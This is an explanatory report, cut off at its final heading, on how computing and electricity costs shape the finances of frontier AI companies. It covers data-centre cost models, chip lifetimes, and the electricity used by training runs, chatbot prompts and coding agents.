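# How computing and electricity costs shape the finances of frontier AI companies

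## What it takes to run an AI model, and who pays for it

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are the best-known firms that do little else. Computing is their largest expense, and it takes a great deal of electricity. Anthropic expects the American AI industry to need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity over the next several years. Many people in and around the industry conclude from this that electricity drives the companies' finances, and some of them want to move data centres to wherever power is cheap or plentiful, including into orbit. Whether they are right depends on who pays for the electricity, how much of a company's money goes on it, and what contracts the company has to sign to get it.

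### Two kinds of work on the same machines

Training is the calculation that produces a model. Computers run a vast quantity of text and other data through a program and adjust billions of numbers inside it until its predictions are good. This can take months, and the company pays for all of it before the model earns anything. Inference is the running of the finished model to answer users. The model produces its answer one token at a time. A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one, and companies set their prices by the token. The cost of a training run doesn't depend on how many people later use the model, but the cost of inference rises with every question. Inference brings the money back, as the chief executive of CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing, told shareholders in its *2025 Annual Report*.

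Both jobs are done by accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs that carry out many simple calculations at once. A data centre houses thousands of them, wired together to work on one problem, along with their power supply and cooling. The industry calls the use of this machinery "compute", and companies either buy the machinery outright or rent it by time or capacity. At the end of 2025 CoreWeave ran 43 data centres on a little over 850 megawatts, an average of about 20 megawatts each. The largest new sites are far bigger, and Anthropic expects that training a single model will soon take gigawatts.

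Those figures measure power, the rate at which machines draw electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time. A 2-kilowatt kettle draws 2 kilowatts whenever it is on, so boiling water for three minutes uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours of energy. A gigawatt is enough to run half a million such kettles at once, and a data centre draws most of its power day and night. Power companies charge for energy by the kilowatt-hour each month, but someone has to build wires, transformers and power plants large enough for the peak in kilowatts, often years ahead. A company can therefore find cheap energy but have no connection through which to draw it.

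Some of a data centre's power never reaches its computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power divided by the power its computers draw (the IT power). Epoch AI, a research group, assumes a PUE of 1.14 in its model of a typical large American data centre, so a site with 1 gigawatt of computers draws 1.14 gigawatts. The extra 0.14 gigawatts goes mostly to cooling.

### Where a customer's dollar goes

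Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In the second quarter it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to prospectus figures cited in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Compute therefore cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue, down from $1.60 in 2025 as a whole, a figure given in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

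The 48 cents go to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other cloud providers, which own the data centres and the chips. Their accounts combine AI with shopping, search and office software, so it is easier to see where the money goes next at CoreWeave, which does little except rent out AI computing. Of each dollar CoreWeave earned in 2025, about 45 cents covered depreciation, mostly on servers and network equipment. Most of this is money that CoreWeave pays the chip maker when it buys the machines, then spreads over their working life in its accounts. Another 24 cents went on interest, and 28 cents on what CoreWeave calls cost of revenue, which covers rent for buildings, the staff who run them, electrical installations, and utilities including power.

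CoreWeave's accounts don't list power separately, but they give enough information to estimate a range. Utilities spending rose by about $76 million in 2024 and by about $203 million in 2025. It cannot have exceeded $69 million in 2023, because that was the company's entire cost of revenue. So CoreWeave paid between $279 million and $348 million for utilities in 2025, or 5 to 7 cents per dollar of revenue, plus any power costs included in its rent. If Anthropic's suppliers spent their money in the same proportions, about 3 cents of the customer's original dollar would go to a power company. This is only a rough guide, because most of those suppliers are much larger than CoreWeave and buy on different terms.

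An AI company rarely pays those 3 cents as a separate charge. It pays a price for compute that covers the supplier's electricity, chips, rent, interest and profit. *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* (Worland, 2026) notes that AI labs have so far relied largely on data centres that other companies built. Anthropic has begun to change this with a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which it leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated buildings, but its partners still secure the land and the power. The clearest exception is a group of planned sites with their own gas-fired generators, where Anthropic will bear the fuel costs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026). Global Data Center Hub adds that the contracts set no ceiling on those costs.

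### Costs, losses and contracts

Accelerators and buildings are capital costs, which the owner pays once for assets that last for years. Electricity and wages are running costs, which recur for as long as the site operates. To add the two together, analysts convert each purchase price into an annualised cost, an equal yearly charge that covers the purchase and the return investors expect on the money tied up in it. Epoch AI sets this charge at 24% of the price for servers and 13% for buildings, so $100 million of servers counts as $24 million a year. The percentage depends heavily on how long the asset lasts. Assuming a longer life for accelerators lowers their yearly cost, so the same electricity bill makes up a larger share of the total.

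A headline about a company's loss may refer to its operating loss or its net loss, and the two can differ widely. CoreWeave's operating loss in 2025, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue, was $46 million. Its net loss, which also includes interest, tax and other items, was $1,167 million, because interest came to $1,229 million. A net loss can also come from bookkeeping. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 to a rise in the value of its shares, which forced the company to revalue notes that convert into them. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same period.

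Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for everything it reserves, so a company that reserves 1,000 accelerators and uses only 600 still pays for 1,000. Some very large contracts are much less binding. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns AI data centres, nearly $45 billion over three years for computing. But either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The $45 billion is therefore closer to a forecast than to a fixed obligation.

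### Three readings of the claim

Elon Musk expects orbit to become the cheapest place to run AI within about three years. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that energy makes up only 10 to 15% of the total cost of a data centre. Musk replied that outside China, electricity output is roughly flat while chip output is climbing, R&D World reported. Patel was asking about the price of electricity and Musk was answering about its supply, so both could be right. The long contracts a company must sign to get electricity could also affect its finances, in a way that has little to do with this year's price or supply. The claim that electricity drives AI companies' finances can therefore refer to price, supply or contracts, and each needs its own evidence.

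If electricity made up enough of the price of compute, a company with cheaper power could undercut its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that the cost of intelligence should eventually fall to near the cost of electricity, as reported in Beebom's *Sam Altman Reveals ChatGPT’s Energy Bill and the Road to Superintelligence*. For that to happen, the chips and buildings behind each answer would have to become almost free. Analysts find that chips account for most of the cost of present-day data centres. In the model behind Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), computing hardware accounts for $25.6 billion of the $37.6 billion that a one-gigawatt site on the grid costs over five years. On Patel's numbers, halving the price of power would reduce the total cost by only 5 to 7.5%.

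Chips cost about the same wherever they are installed, so a builder choosing between Texas and orbit needs to compare only the other costs. Power can be a large share of those costs even if it is a small share of the total. Forethought holds hardware costs constant across its sites to isolate these differences, and treats energy as the main argument for building in space.

If electricity is what limits growth, companies have the customers, the money and even the chips, but not enough power to switch more machines on. Late in 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke of having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", as Tom's Hardware reported. Elon Musk told an audience in March 2026 that "You're power constrained on Earth", according to Michigan Public's *Big tech's next move is to put data centers in space* (2026). Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google,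 has warned that the industry is "running out of electricity", according to Fortune (2026). At Epoch AI's rate, $1 billion of servers costs its owner $20 million for every month it stands idle. Electricity could therefore be a small part of a company's costs and still limit how much it can sell.

Companies' actions are better evidence of a power shortage than their executives' statements, since an executive who sells rockets has a commercial interest in saying that power on Earth is scarce. Signs of a shortage would include finished chips sitting unused until they can be connected to power, long queues for grid connections, and buyers paying well above the going rate to get power sooner. One purchase already looks like such a sign, because a software company would probably not want generators if the grid could serve it in time. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to take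 over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators for about $3.4 billion, although the seller's adviser has identified the buyer only as an AI lab. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) calls it the largest deal of its kind by an AI company.

Other shortages can be mistaken for a shortage of electricity. Nadella was complaining about a lack of finished buildings with power and water, so construction may have held Microsoft back as much as electricity did. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had contracts for about 3.1 gigawatts but had little more than a quarter of that in use. Slow construction, late chips or late grid connections could each explain the gap. Forethought also doubts that power is a hard limit. Manufacturers can build more turbines, and a data centre can run off the grid on gas, solar panels and batteries at a higher price. If Forethought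 is right, companies can eventually get the power they need by paying more, and the open questions are how long that takes and how much they lose in the meantime.

Companies that build power plants for data centres have to borrow, and lenders want a customer who will pay for decades. Anthropic has accepted 20-year terms, with payments that rise every year, for some of its dedicated power and data centres, while its equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom run for five years. The power contract would therefore outlast several generations of chips. Global Data Center Hub, a newsletter for data centre investors, regards power as the tightest constraint in the prospectus for this reason. It argues that chips can serve as security for a chip lease, whereas a gas plant built for one tenant doesn't provide lenders with similar security. That seems a little strong, as only a plant without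 a grid connection would be unable to sell its power to someone else.

Long-term spending commitments are most dangerous to a company whose income is short-term, as much of Anthropic's is. Kahn points out that many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of its compute spending regardless. Electricity is to blame for that risk only if power accounts for a good part of the committed spending, and chips also come with long contracts. In one deal described by Epoch AI, investors led by funds that the asset manager Apollo runs committed $34.5 billion in loans to an equipment company, which buys more than a gigawatt of Google TPU systems, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the investors from the rent. Broadcom backs $30 billion of the debt. Per gigawatt, the loans come to perhaps fifteen times the reported price of the gas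 generators. However, the generators also need fuel, and Anthropic has agreed to pay whatever that costs at its planned gas-fired sites.

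## A one-gigawatt data centre, cost by cost

CoreWeave reports power together with other utilities, so its accounts give only a range for its electricity bill. Epoch AI has estimated electricity separately in a cost model of a hypothetical American data centre with 1 gigawatt of IT power, owned and run by a large cloud company. The estimated total is $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt, and electricity makes up about 7% of it.

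### The cost lines

The owner spends about $38 billion before the site is finished, then $0.9 billion a year to run it, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers account for 60% of the total yearly cost when the $38 billion is converted to a yearly charge. The other amounts in the table follow from these totals and the electricity calculation below. The split between networking and buildings is the least precise because it depends on figures that Epoch AI rounded.

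| Cost | Main basis of the estimate | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 racks, each with 72 accelerators | $5.1 billion |
| Networking | The rest of the computing cluster's price | about $1.0 billion |
| Building, substations and fibre links to other sites | US construction costs, plus 7–10% for liquid cooling | about $1.5 billion |
| Electricity | 2024 industrial power prices | $0.6 billion |
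| Maintenance, labour, land, taxes and water | Industry estimates, wage data, land and water prices | $0.3 billion |

Land adds little to the upfront cost. Data centre land averaged $244,000 an acre in 2024 (Quartz, 2026), so even a thousand acres would add less than 1%. Taxes are also low, partly because most states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax, which Epoch AI therefore sets at zero. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, uses a separate financial model of a 100-megawatt site. It estimates that losing typical state tax breaks would cost an American owner about three-quarters as much as a doubling of the power price.

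### Turning a purchase into a yearly cost

Servers go out of date much sooner than buildings do, so Epoch AI annualises the two separately. It multiplies each purchase price by

r(1 + r)^n / ((1 + r)^n − 1)

where r is the yearly return that investors require and n is the life of the asset in years. A bank can use the same formula to work out the payments on a fixed-rate mortgage. For r, Epoch AI takes the average return that lenders and shareholders expect in the computer services industry.

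With a return of 9% and a life of five and a half years, (1 + r)^n is about 1.61, and the formula gives 0.09 × 1.61 / 0.61, or 0.24. With the same return and a 14-year life, it gives 0.13. Those are Epoch AI's factors for servers and buildings, although other combinations of return and lifetime would produce them too. A company's accounts would show a smaller annual charge for the same servers. If the company spreads a $100 cost evenly over five and a half years, it records $18 of depreciation a year. The other $6 of the $24 annualised cost is the return on the money tied up in the servers.

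### The electricity bill

The computers can draw 1,000,000 kilowatts. With a PUE of 1.14, the whole site draws 1,140,000 kilowatts at full load. Epoch AI assumes that it draws 71% of this on average, or 809,400 kilowatts. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it uses 7.09 billion kilowatt-hours. Epoch AI's price is 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average of state industrial prices weighted towards states with more data centre projects. The annual electricity bill is therefore about $591 million, or 7% of $8.5 billion.

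Nvidia's profit is a much bigger cost than electricity. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs $35 billion to build and that about 29% of that goes to Nvidia as gross profit, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). That is roughly $10 billion, enough to pay for 17 years of the data centre's electricity at the annual cost Epoch AI estimates.

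Bernstein's own estimate of the electricity bill is higher, at $1.3 billion a year. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, gives the same figure for a newer type of site in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Bernstein assumes a price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and its total matches a site that draws a full gigawatt day and night. Epoch AI's estimate is lower only because it assumes a lower price and a lower average load. If the bill in Epoch AI's model were $1.3 billion, electricity would be 14% of the yearly cost. So the 10 to 15% that Dwarkesh Patel put to Elon Musk is reasonable for a site with expensive power, but about twice as high as it should be for a typical American one.

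### Changing the assumptions

Doubling the power price adds about 7% to the yearly cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that industrial power costs about three times as much in the United Kingdom as in the United States. At triple the price Epoch AI assumes, electricity would make up 18% of the total. Electricity would cost as much as everything else combined at about $1.12 per kilowatt-hour, which is more than 13 times Epoch AI's price and far above any plausible American price.

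The lifetime of the computing equipment matters far more. Epoch AI calculates that the yearly total rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. The difference is about ten times the yearly electricity bill. Electricity's share of the total would be under 5% with three-year equipment and about 8% with seven-year equipment, even though the site would use the same amount of power.

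A late start can also cost more than expensive power, because a data centre's revenue is much larger than its electricity bill. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay reduces the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt site by $543 million, or about 5.5%, while doubling the price of electricity reduces it by $441 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. Its electricity would cost about $5 million a month, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for a one-gigawatt site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that a company should be willing to pay at least double the usual American price for power if this gets the site running a year sooner.

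These results depend on high rents. The Carnegie paper assumes that a GB200 chip initially earns $10 an hour, and says that its revenue estimates are much less certain than its cost estimates. If rents fell, a delay would cost less and the power price would matter more, because profits would be smaller. Even a small cost can matter to a company close to breaking even. CoreWeave would have avoided its operating loss in 2025 if its utilities had cost about 15% less.

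### What a gigawatt costs to build

Published estimates of the cost of building one gigawatt of data centre capacity range from about $30 billion to $60 billion, partly because they define a gigawatt differently. In its database of the largest AI data centres, Epoch AI estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. The second figure is lower because cooling and other overheads use some of the facility's power, so each gigawatt supports fewer servers.

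Most of the remaining gap comes from the computing hardware. Bernstein's $35 billion is for Nvidia's GB200 racks at $5.9 million each, made up of $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for the building and equipment around it. Foxconn's $47 billion is for Vera Rubin, the generation after the GB200's Blackwell family, with 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. Barclays uses $50 billion to $60 billion and attributes 65 to 70% of it to computing and networking, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia's 'Jensen Math' Of $50 Billion Revenue Per GW* (2025). Nvidia has given the same $50 billion to $60 billion range. Bernstein thinks Nvidia is looking ahead to future chips, which will cost more per gigawatt.

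| Estimate | Total per gigawatt | Computing hardware | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, GB200 | $35 billion | $20 billion | $15 billion |
| Epoch AI's database, server power | $44 billion | $30 billion | $14 billion |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin | $47 billion | $32 billion | $15 billion |
| Barclays | $50–60 billion | $33–42 billion | $15–21 billion |

The first three estimates differ by $12 billion in total, but by only about $1 billion excluding computing hardware. A gigawatt of new chips uses no more electricity than a gigawatt of old ones, so if hardware keeps getting more expensive per gigawatt, electricity's share of the cost will fall unless power prices also rise. The trend isn't certain, though. Epoch AI's previous model, which used a smaller site, older H100 servers and some different prices, came to $10.8 million per megawatt a year, compared with $8.5 million in the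 current one.

### What the model leaves out

Epoch AI's estimate is for a hypothetical site, and real costs vary with location, financing and tax deals. The most important limit is that the estimate assumes all power comes from the grid. A company that builds its own gas plant pays for turbines upfront and then for fuel, so some of its electricity spending becomes a capital cost. Epoch AI expects on-site generation to make the facility more expensive, and the 7% figure is of little use for such a site.

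The model also uses power prices from 2024, before capacity prices rose sharply on some American grids. It assumes a grid connection is available, although the site needs one that can carry 1.14 gigawatts, well above its average draw of about 0.81 gigawatts.

In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky shares Forethought's doubt that power is a hard limit, since operators who can afford the chips can probably afford the power. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by using gas turbines, though manufacturers might not supply turbines so quickly if every company did the same at once.

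### When to switch off an old chip

The 7% share matters to someone deciding whether to build a data centre. For someone who already owns one, the money spent on the chips is gone, and electricity is one of the few costs they can still avoid. The owner is therefore better off running an old chip as long as renting it out brings in more than its electricity and upkeep cost, even if that income will never repay the purchase price.

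Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, draws 700 watts by itself, according to the technical guide Lynx Cortex. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and the network, which gives 1,274 watts. A PUE of 1.14 brings the total to 1,452 watts, so running an H100 at full load for an hour uses about 1.45 kilowatt-hours. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 12 cents. Lynx Cortex allows less power for the other parts of the server, and its figures give a cost of about 8 cents.

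Buying the chips costs far more than powering them. A server with eight H200 chips, the H100's close successor, sells for about $450,000, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. At Epoch AI's factor of 0.24, each chip and its share of the server costs $13,500 a year, or $1.54 an hour. Electricity adds 12 cents an hour, for a total of $1.66. After the purchase, electricity is most of what the owner can still save.

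Current rents are well above that. An H100 rents for about $2 to $12 an hour without a long contract, with a market median near $3.39 (Narahari, *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*). Electricity costs about 4% of the median rent. Renting the chip out for only one hour in ten at that rate would cover its electricity, even if it drew full power the whole time. The lowest offer in IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) is $1.49 an hour. An owner who paid the H200 server's price would lose money at that rent, but would lose more by switching the chip off, because the rent is 12 times the cost of the electricity.

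Many owners receive less than the posted price, since large customers get discounts for long contracts. Even so, the median rent would have to fall by about 96% before electricity alone justified retiring an H100. For an owner paying double Epoch AI's price for power, the fall would have to be about 93%. Including upkeep would lower both figures somewhat.

The calculation is different at a site with no power to spare, because an old chip there takes up power that a new one could use. The venture investor Tunguz reported that Nvidia's B200 rented for $4.95 an hour in April 2026, $1.80 (57%) more than the older H200. If the B200 drew less than 57% more power, it would bring in more money from the same connection, and the owner would gain by replacing the H200 as long as the extra income covered the cost of the new chip. The price of electricity hardly affects this choice, so owners who are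 short of power can have reason to replace old chips long before electricity costs alone would justify it.

*Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists frequent upgrades among the main expenses of AI data centres, along with power and cooling. An owner with spare power can avoid some of those upgrades by keeping the old chips and adding new ones.

### How long chips stay useful

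Investors argue about how long the chips will last because their lifetime changes the yearly cost so much. Between 2020 and 2024, many large technology companies lengthened the server lifetimes they assumed in their accounts, which lowered their yearly depreciation and raised their reported profits. In 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers while Meta lengthened its estimate again, according to the National Law Review.

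Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, thinks the assumed lives are too long. He contends that the hardware becomes obsolete in two to three years, Dubach writes. He estimates that the industry will understate its depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and so overstate its profits, according to the newsletter The Dig. Burry was betting against Nvidia's shares, so he stood to gain if investors agreed with him.

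Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because the chips last that long in practice, and that A100 chips from 2020 are still running. CoreWeave pointed to five-year customer contracts and to resale values of 95% for older chips (Duprey, 2026, *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?*). Both companies have an interest in long lifetimes, since Nvidia sells the chips and CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy them.

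Nvidia's point about the A100 is weaker than it sounds, because an owner will keep a chip running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep, which for an H100 might be 20 or 30 cents an hour. A six-year-old chip can be in use all day and still have been a bad investment. Kawa, writing for Sherwood News, similarly distinguishes the five to six years that large cloud companies use in their accounts from the time a chip helps to make money. CoreWeave's contracts and resale values are more useful evidence because they are closer to showing how much old chips earn.

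H100 rents also count against Burry, at least for now. The H100 has been on the market for about four years, and at the median price it brings in $2.41 an hour if customers rent it 71% of the time. That is more than the $1.66 an hour that electricity and a new server would cost, although the owner also has to pay for networking and the building. But chips were in short supply when these prices were recorded. The B200's rent more than doubled in six weeks in the spring of 2026, according to Tunguz, and rents could fall just as quickly once chip makers catch up with demand. Owners would then keep most of their old chips running but would still have to write down the chips' value.

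## The electricity used by one training run and one answer

Electricity is about 7% of the yearly cost of a typical American AI data centre. It was about 5% of the cost of the largest training run with a public estimate. It is under 1% of the price of a typical answer, but may be a much larger share for AI agents that work through long tasks.

### Training Grok 4

The electricity that a training run uses is

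accelerators × power each × PUE × hours

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of July 2026 was the one that produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, where one H100-hour is one Nvidia H100 chip running for an hour. A run of that size would take 100,000 H100 chips about 102 days.

Epoch AI multiplies the H100's 0.7 kilowatts by 2.03 to cover the rest of the servers and the network, then by about 0.75, the average share of peak power that training runs draw. With another 20% for cooling and other data centre overhead (a PUE of 1.2), the run used about 310 million kilowatt-hours. That would cost $26 million at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price in Epoch AI's data centre model.

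Epoch AI puts the cost of the run at $490 million, so electricity was about 5% of it. One of Epoch's two methods multiplies the H100-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. The other adds the value the chips lost during the run to the cost of power, at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 20 cents, electricity would have cost $62 million, or about an eighth of the total. The site ran mostly on mobile gas turbines at the time, so any grid price is only a proxy for what xAI paid.

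The number of H100-hours is uncertain because Epoch AI had to estimate it from xAI's vague public statements. This hardly affects the 5% figure, because doubling the hours would double both the electricity cost and the rent. The figure comes from the hourly costs of an H100, which uses about 11 cents of electricity and rents for about $2.

A much smaller run gives a similar result. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the first and longest stage of training the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model, used 1.05 million GPU-hours and 1,423 megawatt-hours. That is 1.36 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour, compared with about 1.26 for Grok 4. At $2 per GPU-hour, electricity would be just under 6% of the cost.

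Electricity was also a minor cost for earlier models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covers frontier models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. On average, energy made up 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy for the final training run. For four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, the paper also includes the cost of experiments and researchers' pay. Energy made up 2 to 6% of that larger total, and staff made up 29 to 49%.

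Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4 times a year. The most expensive one they knew of was GPT-4, at $40 million. Grok 4, released 28 months later, cost about 12 times as much. At the earlier growth rate, it would have cost about eight times as much.

### The power that training needs

The power drawn by the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.2 each year and now exceeds 100 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. The number of calculations in a frontier run grows by a factor of four to five each year. Power grows more slowly because leading chips do about 40% more work per unit of energy each year, and because runs have been getting 26 to 50% longer, which spreads the work over more time. Dividing 4.5 by 1.4 for efficiency and again by 1.4 for length gives 2.3, close to the observed 2.2.

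Epoch AI expects training runs to lengthen more slowly from now on, by 10 to 20% a year. Many already last more than 100 days, and a company that waits too long for its model may find it outdated. Power demand would then grow faster, because longer runs would supply less of the growth in computing. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. A run that drew 4 gigawatts for 100 days would use $800 million of electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. If electricity were still 5% of the total cost, the run would cost $16 billion.

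This forecast doesn't examine in detail whether anyone could supply so much power. Companies can also divide a run between sites, as Google DeepMind has already done. And growth may have been slower than Epoch AI's trend suggests. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts Epoch AI's own data up to August 2026 and finds that power draw has risen about twentyfold since GPT-3 in 2020, growing by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 1.7 a year. But many models have no power estimate, so the chart may be missing recent runs that drew more.

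### Research, training and serving

The final run that produces a released model uses a small part of the computing that goes into research and development. Before it starts, a company runs experiments, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. It puts the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D spending when they sold shares. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an open model, reports about 2 million GPU-hours of production training out of the 9 million that the project received.

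The $26 million for Grok 4 probably leaves out most of the electricity used to develop it. If the final run was a tenth of the development work, and the rest used power at the same rate, the full electricity bill would be about $260 million. Electricity's share of the total cost wouldn't change much, because the chips for the other experiments cost money too.

The rest of a company's computing goes on inference. OpenAI's computing was split about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, while R&D took the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The split differs widely between companies, as Epoch AI shows in a breakdown of their spending:

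| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The Anthropic figures come from press reports near the end of the year and are less reliable than the other two.

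Epoch AI's forecast of training power gives a rougher split for the whole industry, with about a third each for training, experiments and inference. That training share is much higher than OpenAI's figures imply. If half of OpenAI's computing goes to R&D and a tenth of that to final training runs, those runs use only about 5% of the total. The industry figure may include more kinds of training.

OpenAI's computing drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. At an average load of 71%, the figure Epoch AI uses for data centres, it would take less than ten days to use as much electricity as the entire Grok 4 training run.

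### One chatbot prompt

Google measured the energy its Gemini app uses in everyday service and found that the median text prompt took 0.24 watt-hours (0.00024 kilowatt-hours) in May 2025 (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*). The accelerators used 0.14 watt-hours of this, and the processors and memory that support them used 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for busy periods and data-centre overheads such as cooling used about 0.02 each.

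The measurement leaves out training, data storage, the user's device and the networks outside Google's data centres, but it is still broader than most. Google gets 0.10 watt-hours when it counts only the accelerators at its most efficient sites.

At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys enough electricity for about 50,000 of these prompts. Sam Altman has given an average of 0.34 watt-hours for ChatGPT, without explaining what it covers. At that rate, a dollar would cover about 35,000 prompts. Ostrovsky uses a figure of 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, which includes a share of the energy spent on developing the model. A dollar would then cover about 20,000 messages.

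The Gemini figure is a poor guide to Google's total bill because it is a median. Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models behind the app by average energy per prompt, then reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. They used the median because a small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort a picture of typical use. Google has to pay for those prompts too, so its bill depends on the mean, which could be much higher.

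### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, and every token of that working takes energy. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy Nvidia chips used to run 46 models. On average, models wrote 717 tokens in an ordinary conversation and 6,988 when reasoning through a problem. A reasoning answer took about 25 times as much energy as a conversational one.

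The extra tokens explain only a factor of ten, and the rest comes from memory limits. A chip generates answers for many users at once and has to keep the text of each one in memory. Longer answers fill that memory sooner, so the chip can work on fewer of them together and each token takes more energy. On a single Nvidia B200, the model Qwen 3 32B could handle 512 conversations at a time but only 128 reasoning problems.

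Larger models with long prompts may use far more electricity. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an estimate of 33.8 watt-hours for a GPT-5 prompt with 10,000 input tokens, 1,500 output tokens and a high reasoning setting. That is about 140 times what the median Gemini prompt uses.

Agents can use more electricity than a single answer because they call a model repeatedly as they read files, run programs and correct their mistakes. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that coding agents use orders of magnitude more tokens than chat or single reasoning problems. In *AgentStop* (2026), a small model running on consumer hardware made up to 50 or 60 calls per coding task and used about 3 watt-hours on each task it failed. Dividing the work between several agents doesn't usually save energy. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared set-ups on 15 combinations of task and hardware,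 and the multi-agent version never used the least energy.

Nobody outside the companies has measured the energy used by an agent running on a frontier model, and estimates vary widely. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) records ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 752 tasks involved 0.99 billion tokens. EcoLogits, an existing estimator, puts the total energy at about 10 kilowatt-hours, while the paper's own method gives about 250.

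EcoLogits and the method of Vartziotis and colleagues differ mainly in how they treat text that the model has already read. An agent sends the whole history of its work with each call, and the server stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process that history again. These stored tokens made up 95% of the total. EcoLogits doesn't count them. Vartziotis and colleagues argue that the chip still has to fetch the stored results from memory for each new token the model writes, which takes much less energy than a first reading but adds up over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Their reasoning is sound, but they tested their method only on short requests without stored text, so the amount of energy this adds is uncertain.

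The table compares the electricity cost of these tasks at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The energy for Qwen 3 32B is the chip's measured energy times 2.07, which includes the rest of the server, the network and the cooling, using the factors in Epoch AI's data centre model.

| Task | Energy per task | Electricity for 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | $0.02 |
| Reasoning answer, Qwen 3 32B | 1.3 Wh | $0.11 |
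| Long GPT-5 prompt with high reasoning | 33.8 Wh | $2.82 |
| Claude Code task, EcoLogits | about 13 Wh | about $1.10 |
| Claude Code task, counting stored text | about 330 Wh | about $28 |

Even on the higher estimate, the engineer's ten weeks of work used about $21 of electricity.

### Electricity in the price of a million tokens

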